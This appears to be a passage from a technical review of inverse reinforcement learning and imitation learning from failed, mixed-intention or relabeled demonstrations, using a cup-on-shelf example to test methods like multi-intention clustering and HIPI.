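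However, these "failures" were deliberate, not sincere attempts that went wrong. In the simulations, they came from a policy that was optimal for a different reward function, such as one that rewarded collisions. For a real telepresence robot, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 trajectories by an expert and 59 failures in which someone drove a simulated robot into people, followed them or stood too close on purpose. The researchers then learned a reward function from each set, treated the two as the true rewards, and used them to generate the demonstrations for the final comparison.

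The experiments therefore show that a learner can use examples of what to avoid, but not that it can work out what someone was trying to do. In the cup example, the method would need successful demonstrations of the shelf task, which would already reveal the task. Shiarlis and colleagues acknowledge that a failed trajectory is ambiguous because it may be wrong in every respect or in just one.

In 2011, Grollman and Billard developed a method for learning from people who sincerely attempt a task but fail. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) explains that someone has to mark these demonstrations as failures and sort them by whether they overshot or undershot the goal. These labels give much more information than a recording alone, since two attempts that miss on opposite sides practically show where the goal is. The same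 paper notes that methods that can handle unmarked bad demonstrations need most demonstrations to be good.

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses failed demonstrations alongside successful ones to narrow down the possible reward functions. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, but its failures are comparisons between two answers where a reward model's preference is wrong or ambiguous. These are the learner's errors, so they don't help with a demonstration in which a person missed the shelf.

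### Demonstrators with different aims

A collection of recordings may come from people who want different things. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, group unlabeled trajectories by intention and learn a reward function for each group. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. For each trajectory i and intention j, compute the probability that the trajectory came from that intention. This is proportional to ρⱼ × ∏ πⱼ(a | s), where ρⱼ is how common the intention is and the product multiplies the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under that intention's policy.
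2. For each intention, fit a new reward function with inverse RL, giving each trajectory a weight equal to its probability from step 1. Set ρⱼ to the average of these probabilities.

They tested this in a small gridworld with puddles, using 12 trajectories from two experts. Both experts went to the goal, but only one avoided the puddles. The algorithm separated the clear cases and assigned the ambiguous ones partly to each expert. For instance, it gave one trajectory by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert.

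In a driving simulator, one person imitated four kinds of driver. Two avoided collisions and two hit every car. Within each pair, one stayed on the road and the other didn't mind leaving it. Given a new trajectory from one of these drivers, the algorithm used the earlier groups of trajectories to identify the likely driver. This led to better driving, by that driver's standards, than learning from the new trajectory alone or pooling all the data as if it came from one driver.

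The number of intentions doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) starts the grouping from clusters of trajectories with similar features.

Grouping can help with occasional errors, because a trajectory with one odd action may still fit its group best. But the algorithm can wrongly treat a common error as an intention. Suppose 100 people try to put a cup on a shelf and 30 of them leave it at the table edge. Those 30 trajectories are much more probable under a reward for leaving the cup at the edge than under a reward for putting it on the shelf, so the algorithm will probably find two intentions, with 30 percent of people wanting the cup at the edge. A learner driver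 who hits several cars by accident may also look like the drivers who hit cars on purpose.

The opposite assumption is also possible. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) notes that a set of demonstrations can be attempts at different tasks or attempts at the same task by different experts. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that most earlier work on multiple experts assumed that the experts shared an aim and differed only in reliability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) also looks at differences in skill. An observer of the cups would need to allow for differences in both skill and aim, but couldn't tell the two apart from the final positions alone. If 30 of 100 cups are at the edge, all 100 people may have wanted the shelf, or 30 may have wanted the edge.

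Commanded tasks could break this tie. If someone asks 100 people to put the cup on the shelf and 30 leave it at the edge, the observer can estimate that e is about 30 percent and use that estimate to interpret the actions of people whose aims are unknown. This approach assumes that people acting on their own are about as clumsy as people who were asked.

### Relabeled demonstrations as extra data

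A robot can also learn from demonstrations without any claim about what the demonstrator intended. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) start with demonstrations by experts who tried to reach known goals. They relabel steps with states that the expert reached later in the same demonstration, as HER does with an agent's own attempts. They call this data augmentation, the usual term for making additional training examples out of existing ones.

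The new goal is hypothetical. If the expert had wanted to reach the intermediate state, they would have taken the same steps to get there. This holds if the demonstration follows a fastest path, because every part of a fastest path is itself a fastest path between its endpoints. The expert's original goal is still known.

With only 20 demonstrations, this relabeling improved behavior cloning in all four simulated environments. On a map of four rooms connected by narrow openings, a policy cloned from the original labels couldn't reach many of the places the experts had passed through.

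The assumption of a fastest path fails for the cup because the person's hand first rose toward the shelf. The whole movement is therefore a poor example of how to put a cup at the table edge. The first half may still be a good example of how to lift a cup, and a robot could use it for that.

Ding and colleagues also tested experts that took random actions 10 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the environment. With these experts' demonstrations, adding behavior cloning to HER barely improved on HER alone. A method that rewards the agent for behaving like the expert still benefited from the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this method can reward any step in roughly the right direction, even if the agent doesn't copy the expert's exact action.

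### What HIPI means by intentions

Eysenbach and colleagues seem to make a stronger claim for HIPI when they write of inferring the "intentions" behind an agent's past experience. Taken literally, this is odd, because the agent's commanded tasks are already recorded. In the gridworld with crossing paths, D was a useful label for steps on the path from A to B, but the agent need not have been trying to reach D.

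Their paper also describes the method more carefully, as assuming that the experience was optimal for some task and inferring which one. It states that the aim of every experiment is "to maximize the task reward, not to imitate an expert". On this reading, an intention is just a task that the behavior suits, and the experiments fairly test whether labeling experience with such tasks helps an agent learn.

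HIPI-BC comes closest to inferring what a demonstrator wanted, because it relabeled demonstrations that had no task labels. But the demonstrators were competent, so the task they did well was nearly always the one they had attempted. Failed attempts would have been a harder test. If someone at the simulated desk had tried to push a button and moved a block instead, HIPI-BC might have labeled the recording as moving a block. Because the experimenters tell the trained policy which task to perform, it could still have earned a high return, and nobody could have told from the return that the person had meant to push the button.
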